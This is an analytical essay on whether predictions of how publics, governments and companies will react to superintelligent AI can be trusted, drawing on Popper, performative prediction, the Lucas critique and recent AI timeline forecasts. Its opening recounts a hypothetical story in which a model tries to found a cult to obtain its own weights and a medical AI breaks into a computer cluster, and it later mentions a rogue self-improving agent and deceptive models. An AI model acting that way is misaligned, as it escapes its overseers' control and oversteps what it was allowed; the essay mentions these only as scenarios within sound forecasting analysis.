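# Can we predict how a future society would react to superintelligent AI?

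## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligent AI is artificial intelligence that far outperforms humans, individually and in groups, at almost all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but governments, companies and researchers already plan for one. Many of their plans include guesses about how people will react, such as whether voters would demand a halt, a rival state would race or negotiate, or a company would switch off a profitable product after it hurt someone. This report calls such guesses reaction predictions, which are claims about what publics, officials, companies or states will do when a given AI capability appears or an incident occurs. The easiest way to make one is to ask what people would do now. But society may have changed a good deal by the time the event comes, and there is an argument that this makes reaction predictions unreliable, though it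 is easy to overstate.

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn made a prediction of this sort in a story about the next few decades. In the story, someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to found a cult to get its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a medical AI breaks into a large computer cluster. People are concerned, and then they forget. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a passage from the story in which billions of dollars of damage stay in the news for a few days, much as an oil spill would. Hobbhahn's explanation is that the people who consume the news haven't changed, even though the technology has.

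The prediction depends on that assumption about news audiences and on several others. News outlets must still drop a story once it stops being new. There must be no agency responsible for investigating AI accidents and grounding similar systems in the meantime, as aviation authorities can do after a crash. Voters must care more about other things, legislators must be reluctant to hurt a rich industry, and most people must see each accident as a one-off. These assumptions were a reasonable description of the United States in 2022, but they aren't facts about AI, and the story covers decades in which almost everything else is transformed.

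### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. How a society reacts to an AI capability or incident depends on its institutions, its values, what its members know, and which people and organisations are the leading actors.
2. These will change substantially before superintelligent AI arrives.
3. People today cannot foresee the changes well.
4. So reaction predictions that rest on today's society are unreliable.

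Premise 2 concerns intervening change, which is change that happens between a prediction and the event it predicts. Hardly anyone denies that there will be some, although Kokotajlo (2020) remarks in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* that people reasoning about advanced AI usually picture it arriving in a world like the present one. The philosopher Toby Ord stated premise 3 compactly in 2014, when he wrote for the Global Priorities Project that we are "nearsighted with respect to time", so a distant threat's form, its likelihood and the best ways to address it are all hard to make out. Ord was asking when work on existential risk does the most good. Nearsightedness favours later work (the economist Robin Hanson has also made a case for waiting), but Ord went straight on to effects that favour early work, such as the chance to correct a wrong course.

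Premise 1 needs the most careful reading of the three, although it looks the safest. Some reactions don't depend on the kind of society people live in. People run from a burning building under any system of government, for example. The argument works only if reactions to superintelligent AI depend on society strongly enough that a plausible change in society would alter them.

A little probability helps here. Write $R$ for some reaction, $s$ for a possible state of society when the event happens, and $s_0$ for society as it is today. The forecast ought to be an average over all the states society might be in:

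$$P(R) = \sum_s P(R \mid s)\,P(s)$$

A forecaster who holds society fixed reports $P(R \mid s_0)$ instead. Her error is

$$P(R \mid s_0) - P(R) = \sum_s P(s)\,\big[P(R \mid s_0) - P(R \mid s)\big]$$

Premise 1 means that the bracket is often far from zero. Premise 2 puts most of the probability on states other than $s_0$. Premise 3 rules out fixing the forecast by working out what the future society will look like and using that in place of $s_0$. The formula also shows that the naive forecast is about right when the reaction is about equally likely in every state that has a real chance of occurring, or when the differences between states happen to cancel.

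### Four channels

The size of the bracket depends on the case. The examples below are possibilities, not forecasts, and they show how a change in institutions, values, knowledge or actors could reverse a reaction.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. If a government did this and Hobbhahn's virus then escaped, officials with staff, legal powers and a prepared plan could halt similar systems within days, whether or not newspapers were still covering it. Without that capacity, the same accident might lead only to a few hearings.

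Values can change faster than people tend to assume. Kokotajlo points out that radical ideologies have spread through entire nations within about a decade, such as communism, fascism, China's Cultural Revolution and the First Great Awakening, a religious revival in colonial America. He also mentions that greater public attention to AI could lead to an AI rights movement. A company that switches off a misbehaving model today can expect approval or indifference, but the shutdown itself could cause a scandal in a country where millions of people believe that AI systems have rights.

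Knowledge includes both what people know about AI and how well a society sorts true claims from false ones. The researcher Stefan Schubert, whom Barnett quotes with approval, made an objection to Hobbhahn's story that depends on what people know. He wrote that people understand oil spills and do not normally take one as a sign that more are coming, but that they would be much more alarmed by harm from a new technology that few people understand and that grows more powerful every year. This seems right about a society new to AI. But if unfamiliarity causes the alarm, familiarity could remove it, and a public that has lived through twenty years of minor AI accidents may well react to the next one as it would to an oil spill. Kokotajlo describes a worse possibility, in which online propaganda, deepfakes and better tools of persuasion make a society less able to identify problems and agree on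 what is true. People might then not react to the accident because half of them do not believe it happened.

The prediction also depends on who the leading actors are. Private companies now do most frontier AI development, and a government that learns of an accident at one of them has reasons to expose it. Kokotajlo raises the possibility that major nations will begin megaprojects to build advanced AI themselves. A government running such a project has reasons to classify an accident at its own laboratory, so we would predict secrecy instead of a public inquiry, even with the same voters and largely the same laws.

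### What arrives before superintelligence

Premise 2 concerns what happens "before superintelligent AI arrives", so it depends on what counts as superintelligent and what is likely to come earlier. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do about the full range of intellectual work humans do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines AGI as AI that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

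They limit those imaginary experts to the technology of 2010 because human performance improves as people get better tools and textbooks. A threshold defined against "humans" would therefore rise over time. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. The usual definition, from Holden Karnofsky in 2016, is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) observe in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that a system could meet that definition without reaching human-level ability. They also complain, fairly, that people use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and diplomacy but little of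 the rest of the economy; electricity altered daily life almost everywhere; the industrial revolution changed the trajectory of population, wealth and health. They describe the last kind of change, borrowing from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, as a phase transition "in which the old parameters no longer hold". A forecaster who projects present-day reactions across such a transition is assuming that those parameters still hold.

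On these definitions, a society that encounters superintelligence has probably already had AGI, if only briefly, and may also have been through an upheaval the size of the industrial revolution. Genewein and colleagues think there may be a series of transformative changes rather than the single great step commonly pictured when AGI appears.

### Change from passing years and change from AI

Some intervening change happens simply because time passes. Older people die and younger people with different views take their place, which demographers call cohort replacement. Governments fall, wars begin, and courts overturn doctrines. These changes would continue even if AI research stopped tomorrow, and on average more of them happen in forty years than in three.

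AI itself also causes change, which depends much more on its capabilities and how widely they spread than on how much time passes. Genewein and colleagues estimate this spread by assuming that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, which they consider conservative. A job that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They say the figures could be off by some orders of magnitude. Even so, a prediction that assumes a handful of companies control some dangerous capability could go out of date quickly, without any change of generation or government.

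The engineer Eric Drexler has applied this idea to defence. In his scenario, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) summarises it, someone eventually builds a dangerous self-improving agent, but by then humans have a wide range of superintelligent services to detect the rogue system, plan a response and design weapons against it. Officials who might panic or freeze today would have these services to help them. In *Rethinking Our Options*, published in AI Prospects, Drexler extends the idea to states, arguing that better verification would make new security arrangements possible and material abundance would change how rivals compete. If he is right, a prediction that two great powers would race because neither can check on the other rests on a limitation that AI might remove.

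How much AI changes society before superintelligence arrives depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik expects a soft takeoff, with many sectors of society adjusting together to incremental advances, though he does not rule out a harder one in which a single project gets far ahead of the others. A soft takeoff would leave time for AI to change society a great deal, making predictions based on today's society less reliable. Such predictions would be more reliable if a hard takeoff happened a few years from now, because society would have changed little by then, although a hard takeoff would be more dangerous.

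### Three conclusions people draw

Some people who accept the premises conclude that forecasters should be less confident in their predictions of how a future society would react. Others conclude that nobody can predict anything about the reaction, and still others that later societies will cope better than ours would. The premises support only the first conclusion.

An invented case shows how that works. A forecaster is 95% sure that regulators would do nothing after a certain kind of accident, if it happened today. She gives a 60% chance that society changes in relevant ways before the accident comes, and for those futures she has no idea, so she puts inaction at 50%. Her forecast should be 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is 0.68. She has lost a lot of confidence but still thinks inaction about twice as likely as action. (The argument bites hardest on extreme probabilities like hers. Someone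 who starts at 50% may move either way, or stay put.)

To conclude that we can predict nothing, one would have to show that no influence on reactions persists, or that whatever persists makes no difference to the outcome. That is a much stronger claim than premise 3, and some influences may persist. Barnett bases his own expectations on several: people think ahead, they often take advice from well-informed experts, and they naturally care about not being killed by AI. He may overrate how far such dispositions settle policy, but they are not peculiar to the 2020s. Genewein and colleagues write flatly that the future is unpredictable, but they also recommend working with a range of models, tracking quantitative indicators and revising forecasts often. Their advice concerns the pace of technology, but it applies equally well to reactions. Conditional predictions also remain possible. For example,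 "If an agency has the power to ground AI systems, it will use it after a fatal accident" may be true or false, but the creation of such an agency would not make it out of date.

The claim that later societies will cope better needs the premise that the changes will on balance be improvements and will come soon enough. Barnett comes close to supplying it. He criticises what he calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the habit in AI risk stories of having society ignore the danger, and he expects regulation to grow stricter and broader as capabilities rise. He gives 60–90% odds that before 2035 the United States will adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. This is also a prediction about how society will react, so premises 1 to 3 apply to it as much as to Hobbhahn's. Part of his case is that AI will improve continuously over years,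 which gives people time to study its failures. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, similarly found that four researchers who were optimistic that the safety problem would be solved "by default" all thought sudden jumps in capability relatively unlikely. If they are wrong, people will have much less time to learn.

Intervening changes also need not be improvements. Kokotajlo's list includes better forecasting tools and better ways for groups to coordinate, but also institutional dysfunction, political radicalisation and new technologies of addiction. Premises 1 to 3 give no reason to expect the improvements more than the harms. Barnett concedes that greater attention does not guarantee improvement either. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It made breaking a digital lock illegal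 even when the copying involved did not infringe copyright, and some critics argue that it has discouraged cryptography research around the world while doing little to stop piracy.

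## Theories of whether reactions can be predicted

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known defence of premise 3, that people today cannot foresee the intervening changes well. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked attempts to predict the future from supposed laws or rhythms of history. One of his chief targets was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism.

### Popper's argument

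McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism*, takes the argument from Popper's preface, where it has five steps.

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
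5. So historicism has a misguided aim, and it collapses.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. McDonough's example is antibiotics, which changed history in ways that nobody could have foreseen before their discovery.

Step 2 rests on the idea that you can't know the content of a discovery in advance without having already made it. If a chemist in 1900 could have described penicillin and how to produce it, the discovery would date from 1900. But a forecaster can often tell that people will learn something without knowing what they will learn. In 1961 an engineer could reasonably expect NASA to find out how to land people on the Moon within ten years, though she couldn't have written down the solutions. Popper found step 2 convincing on its own, but he also claimed to have a formal proof. He admitted that the proof was so complicated that many readers might doubt its significance. A critic in Mises Wire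 replies that unforeseen knowledge is likely but not logically guaranteed, and that true laws of history could exist even if Popper were right about knowledge.

Step 3 follows only for the parts of the future that depend on what people learn, because "strongly influences" does not mean "settles everything". According to McDonough, Malthus's warning of mass starvation failed because he couldn't know what people would later learn about farming and population control. New discoveries are much less likely to overturn a forecast that elected officials will care what voters think about AI. A forecaster therefore has to work out case by case whether a given reaction depends on what people learn.

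Popper compared the social world to clouds, which are shapeless and unpredictable, unlike clocks. But we can know that a region's wet season will bring rain without predicting the shape of any cloud. Perhaps we can likewise predict social trends even when we can't predict the details. Popper answered that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. The blog Farnam Street quotes his illustration that watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, won't help someone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

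Someone who has seen only one caterpillar can't predict that it will change into something with wings, but an entomologist who has seen thousands can. The value of past trends similarly depends on which past events we count as comparable. No one has seen a society encounter superintelligence, but there have been many industrial accidents, arms races and fights over regulation. A forecast about one of those therefore has more evidence behind it than a forecast about the whole transition.

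Popper's argument is even less of a problem for predictions about what a society cannot do. He held that scientific theories can rule out some events even when they cannot predict which one will happen. For instance, a government that cannot find secret data centres cannot enforce a ban on them, whatever its voters want. We could therefore rule out an enforced ban but still know little about what the government would do.

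Popper also conceded that his argument leaves room for predictions that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". McDonough illustrates this with an economist who knows the state of the American economy in January 2016 and predicts the next year's growth after a precisely specified tax cut. He contrasts this forecast with Marx's claim that one epoch must follow another, and he doubts that even forecasts like the economist's can reach ten years ahead. Most predictions of how a society would react to superintelligence fall between the economist's forecast and Marx's claim. They concern narrower events than the fall of capitalism, but forecasters can rarely specify the conditions as well as the economist can, and they don't know how far ahead they are predicting.

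### Forecasts that change what they forecast

McDonough adds that Marx helped to make his own forecast wrong. Capitalists could read him too, and the forecast gave them new knowledge of where their system was vulnerable, so they could change their practices before the workers revolted.

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible. His reasoning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, was that any forecast with enough authority and reach will change what people do, and so change the outcome it predicts. A forecast can help bring about that outcome or prevent it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a rumour that a bank will fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money until it does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a traffic service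 has the opposite effect when it reports that a road is clear and drivers then fill it.

Two works of 1954 offered an answer to Morgenstern on whether a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

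To put this precisely, let $p$ be the published probability of some AI disaster and $R(p)$ the probability after people have heard the forecast and acted on it. $R$ is the reaction function. A forecast is self-consistent if

$$R(p^*) = p^*$$

Such a forecast must exist if the outcome stays within fixed limits (here 0 and 1) and $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. $R(p) - p$ cannot be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$, so, because it is continuous, it must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1.

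An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the disaster has a 60% chance of happening if forecasters announce no danger at all, and that each percentage point of risk they announce leads people to take enough precautions to remove half a point. Then

$$R(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$$

If forecasters publish a 60% estimate of a risk, people become alarmed and the risk falls to 30%. If they publish a reassuring 20%, the risk is 50%. Only an estimate of 40% matches the risk after people have reacted to it.

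The self-consistent forecast depends heavily on how strongly people respond. With a slope of $b$ instead of 0.5, it is $0.6/(1+b)$, which gives 50% for a society that responds weakly (a slope of 0.2) and 30% for one that responds very strongly (a slope of 1). The slope depends on whether any agency can act on a warning, how much people value safety, and whether they trust forecasters. All of these may have changed by the time the forecast matters, so a forecast based on today's slope could be wrong.

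Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, uses this point to challenge the 1954 results. To publish the right figure, forecasters must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe them, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it. In the example, if half the public ignores all forecasts, the slope drops to 0.25 and the self-consistent figure rises to 48%. If a forecaster thinks slopes of 0.2 and 1 are equally likely, the figure that will be right on average is 37.5%, but it is certain to be wrong because the actual risk will be either 52.5% or 22.5%.

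Forecasters might be able to find the figure by trial and error. They could publish 60%, see the risk fall to 30%, publish that, see it rise to 45%, and so on through 37.5%, halving the error each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem on when such repeated correction settles down, and in the example its condition is that the slope be smaller than 1. At a slope of exactly 1, the figures swing between 60% and 0% forever. A bigger difficulty is that forecasters can't try again after a catastrophe. They might estimate the slope from smaller accidents, but only if people react to a catastrophe as they do to those accidents and the reaction hasn't changed in the meantime.

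Continuity can also fail, because laws and officials often act on thresholds. Suppose a government suspends AI training whenever the published risk reaches 50%, and that this cuts the true risk from 70% to 20%. Then no published forecast can be correct, because any figure below 50% leaves the risk at 70% and any figure of 50% or more cuts it to 20%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be right on average in such cases by choosing between forecasts at random. In this example, the forecaster would publish a figure just under 50% three times out of five and exactly 50% the other two times. The risk would then average 50%, in line with the published figures.

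An accurate forecast can still be of little use. Perdomo emphasises that a forecast can pass demanding tests of accuracy and explain none of the variation in what happens. In his example, a forecaster who always announces about 50% is right, and the outcome is a coin toss. If she announced 0% or 100%, people's reaction would make the outcome almost certain. Earlier, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

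There is also a question about motives. As *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* argues, a forecaster whose reward depends on accuracy need not publish the self-consistent figure even if she knows it. Take the first example again, with a slope of 0.5, and suppose that a forecaster wants to minimise her expected squared error, which is

$$R(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-R(p))\,p^2 = 2p^2 - 1.7p + 0.6$$

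The forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when she forecasts 42.5%, not 40%. Exaggerating a little frightens people into making the disaster less likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and she gains more from this than she loses by being slightly off. The effect is small here, but it will mislead anyone who reads the forecast as an honest estimate.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas raised the same problem about economic policy in 1976, in a critique that Perdomo credits with marking a turning point in macroeconomic theory. Economists had been using statistical models fitted to past data to compare policies. Lucas objected that the relationships in such a model partly reflect what people expected under the old policy. If the government adopts a new policy, people revise their expectations and behave differently, so those relationships can break down.

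The standard example is a government that raises inflation to create jobs because unemployment was lower in past years of higher inflation. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The old data were accurate, but they came from a time when people weren't expecting that policy.

A planner preparing for AI accidents can make this mistake without publishing a forecast. Suppose she studies ten years of minor accidents, finds that people forget each one within a week, and on that basis sets up a small agency to handle public complaints. No such agency existed during those ten years, and creating it changes the reaction she was planning for. People now have somewhere to complain and someone to blame, reporters have an official to question, and an accident that used to fade in a week may stay in the news for months.

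Lucas's followers tried to solve the problem by basing their models on things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This helps less with superintelligent AI, because technology will have changed most and preferences may change too. It is still sensible to look for things that would stay the same.

### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert, who objected to Hobbhahn's oil-spill comparison, thinks forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. He called this "sleepwalk bias" in a post on LessWrong. In the example with a slope of 0.5, a forecaster with this bias expects a 60% risk because she leaves out the precautions.

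Schubert's examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, and forecasts of environmental disaster and resource shortages. Another is Y2K, the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. He argues that most of these dangers, and perhaps all of them, could have ended in disaster without the effort that people put into averting it.

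Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. People also shift between predicting what will happen and warning of what will happen unless somebody acts. A warning can be right and still be a bad prediction. He notes that an unconditional prediction of disaster may do more good than a warning, because everyone knows that somebody will take some action and can discount the warning. If so, some forecasts of disaster turn out false because they prompted people to prevent it. He adds that optimistic forecasts may also defeat themselves, by persuading people that they don't need to act.

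The readers who replied to him gave examples on both sides. One cited the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always finds a way to avoid slow-moving disasters, with food shortages, nuclear war, oil depletion and American government debt as evidence. Others countered with the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries, the genocide of Native Americans and climate change, all of which people saw coming. One pointed out that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse surprised almost everyone, so the end of the Cold War is weak evidence that people foresee disasters and avoid them. Another defended Malthus, who said that food would run out if population grew unchecked but also described the checks that could prevent this.

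Schubert replied that Adams was making a claim about how things turn out overall, whereas he himself was describing one consideration that makes forecasts too gloomy. He said that other considerations could outweigh it, and that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. He later added that the outcome depends on whether people notice the danger in time and can act on it, and that forecasters probably don't distinguish enough between cases that meet these conditions and cases that don't.

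This is a reasonable position, but the list of examples doesn't establish that the bias is common. As one reader remarked, a proper test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to gather. The test would also have to distinguish between the different ways a prediction of doom can fail. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Ben Landau-Taylor, Palladium, 2026) surveys a century of such predictions, and its cases fall into several groups. The predictions about pollution support Schubert well, because most wealthy countries required cleaner industry during the 1970s and the predicted wasteland never came. The fear that cobalt bombs would irradiate the whole planet does not support him, because weather spreads fallout too unevenly for that to happen, so people didn't need to act to prevent it.

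Landau-Taylor's account of the years between the world wars is harder to classify. After 1918, writers and politicians across the West feared that new weapons would destroy civilisation. Governments spent years trying to prevent this, founding the League of Nations and signing the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships. The Second World War still came, though civilisation survived it. Former prime minister Stanley Baldwin had said the next war would end civilisation. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that governments would react vigorously, but would have been wrong to conclude that they would prevent war.

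Schubert's point is a useful correction to forecasts that leave out human action, but we can't tell from it how much to correct them. Whether his two conditions hold will also depend on the speed of takeoff and on whether people can still agree on what is true. Responses to COVID-19 and Barnett's forecast of stricter AI regulation are both relevant here, but a list of averted disasters isn't enough evidence to assess either.

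### Incentives that may outlast the changes

If anything stays constant while institutions and values change, it may be competition. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces its role in AI forecasting to a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. Vinge argued that superintelligent machines would bring such great advantages that people would do anything to build them first. Unlike a forecast about a particular party or company, his seems to assume only that rivals want to win.

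Suppose two companies can each release a new AI model immediately or spend six months testing it first. If both test, each gains 3. If both release, each gains 1, because accidents hurt the whole industry. If only one releases, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Whatever the other company does, each gains more by releasing (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both release and end up worse off than if they had tested. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would benefit from restraint but each has a reason to leave it to others. The prediction doesn't depend on who runs the companies or which decade it is.

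The prediction depends on the payoffs, which society can change. A fine of 2 on untested releases would make testing the better choice whatever the other company does. This reverses the prediction about what companies will do, even though they respond to incentives in both cases. Better verification, which Drexler expects AI to provide, would make such a fine easier to enforce.

In Palacio-Vera's model, people break a shared rule when the material gain outweighs shame and duty, which can therefore deter them as a fine would. He distinguishes "hermits", who cooperate when they expect that too few others will, from "trackers", who cooperate when they expect others to. A strong enough change in incentives or norms makes both types cooperate regardless of what they expect. Without such a change, the behavior of trackers is hard to forecast. If every laboratory will pause only when it believes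 the others are pausing, a forecast that all of them will race or that all of them will pause can come true if the laboratories trust it. Knowing the incentives is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, because it also depends on what the laboratories believe about one another, which a forecast can change.

Fisher and Severini think that something similar happens with AI as a whole. The belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first, so the race that Vinge predicted depends partly on how many people accept predictions like his. If governments came to think that being second would do them little harm, or that being first would mean losing control of the AI, their desire for advantage could stop pushing them to race, even if it remained as strong as ever.

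States have long remained rivals in the face of new dangers. Landau-Taylor observes that every major technological scare since the First World War has brought calls for world government, and none has produced one. It would be rash to expect the next scare to do so. But the countries that signed the Washington Naval Treaty agreed to limits while they were still rivals, so even if we were confident that states will keep competing, we still wouldn't know whether they will agree to limit that competition.

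The case for stable incentives also assumes that several rivals will still exist and that people will make the rivals' decisions. A single project could get so far ahead that nobody could compete with it, or governments could merge their projects into one. Officials and executives might also hand important decisions to AI systems whose aims differ from theirs. In any of these cases, we could no longer safely predict the reaction from competition, even if people still wanted what they want now.

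## How the arrival date changes the argument

If superintelligent AI arrives in 2027, society's leading politicians will be people we can already name. The next US national election is in November 2028, so nearly all the lawmakers in office at the start of 2027 will still be there at the end of it. If it arrives in 2050, many of the people running governments and laboratories will be people who are students today. Premise 2, that society will change substantially before superintelligence arrives, is therefore doubtful for 2027 and close to certain for 2050. Forecasters disagree about the arrival date by at least 23 years.

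### Current forecasts

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Kokotajlo, who in 2020 listed ways the world might change before AGI. The group's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

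Their forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". But a slowdown would itself be a reaction to AI, so we can't settle the arrival date first and work out the reaction afterwards. A planner who takes the date from this forecast and then asks whether governments will force a pause has already assumed that they won't do it in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule 2027 out. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 45%.

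The group moved its dates mainly because of a 5 November report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR had unusual access to internal data, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish and that its researchers disagreed among themselves on some points.

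Lifland and colleagues inferred from this report that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between about July 2027 and mid-2028.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's median alone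 is a poor summary of his forecast, because he put a 10% chance on a date before June 2027 and another 10% on one after October 2070.

The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November revision moves in the right direction but goes too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He advises against plans that need more time than this, and against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

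AI researchers as a group have given much later dates. In December 2024, the research organisation AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues to take a survey, and it released the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the 1,580 respondents in the analysis gave a 50% chance by 2042 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. In 2016 the corresponding year was 2061. But the new respondents' 50% date for automating every occupation was 2098, which is 56 years later than 2042 and hard to reconcile with that answer. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

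Some direct evidence supports later dates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had released nothing comparable. METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, so Naam and METR could both be right if AI is improving more slowly at messy work than on benchmarks.

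However, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust a late date that rests only on a general expectation of slow progress, but it doesn't show that the next 18 months will go the same way. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, the margins of error widen so quickly that a median may be of little use for making decisions. It is safer to consider how a prediction about society's reaction would change under several arrival dates.

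### How long a prediction might last

The model below is only an illustration, and its main number is invented. Suppose a prediction rests on a few premises about society, for instance that private companies lead AI development and that no agency can ground an AI system after an accident. Suppose too that each year there is a 5% chance that at least one of these premises fails. If the yearly chance is $h$ and each year is independent of the others, the probability that all the premises survive for $t$ years is

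$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

With $h = 0.05$, the premises still hold after three years with probability 0.86, and after 24 years, in 2050, with probability 0.29. If the two dates are equally likely, the average probability is 0.57. (Averaging the dates first gives 13.5 years and a probability of 0.50, which is too low because the curve flattens as it falls.) But 0.57 describes neither case well, because the premises probably hold if AI comes in three years and probably fail if it comes in 24. A planner would do better to consider the two cases separately.

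The forecaster from the earlier example, who was 95% sure that regulators would do nothing after a certain accident, can now put a date on her doubts. If she again falls back to 50% whenever the premises fail, her forecast is

$$0.95\,S(t) + 0.5\,(1 - S(t))$$

This comes to 0.89 for an accident in three years and 0.63 for one in 24 years. She expects inaction in both cases, but she would be unwise to base a plan on that expectation in the 24-year case.

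So far the model has assumed that the premises will fail at their ordinary rate over the next three years, but AI could make that rate much higher. If it triples the yearly chance of failure from 5% to 15%, the premises have a 0.61 probability of surviving three years, about the same as surviving nine and a half years at the original rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, which would be a thousandfold over three more years. Nobody can convert such a figure into a rate of social change, though. For example, Anthropic may have made two years of progress in one, but this didn't make parliaments pass laws twice as fast.

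Other choices of the yearly rate give very different answers:

| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 3 years | Survives 16 years (2042) | Survives 24 years (2050) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 15% | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

No one has counted how often the premises of such predictions fail, so every rate in the left-hand column is a guess. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that published estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI come from no validated model or method, and that policymakers take them too seriously because they are numbers. The same warning applies to this 5%. Repeated surveys can measure how fast attitudes change, which would help with premises about public opinion, but they can't be used to predict how soon a government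 will take over a laboratory. The guess matters far less if superintelligent AI arrives early. Raising the rate from 2% to 10% lowers the three-year figure by about a fifth, but it lowers the 24-year figure from more than half to nearly zero.

Independence is also doubtful, because failures may cluster. Suppose five premises each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, the probability that all five survive 24 years is 0.30. If they only fail together, because it takes something like a major war to upset any of them, the probability is 0.79. The true probability is presumably somewhere in between. A war over Taiwan could put AI development under military control, cut off the supply of chips and change what voters fear, all within a few weeks, but a court ruling on copyright would probably disturb only one premise.

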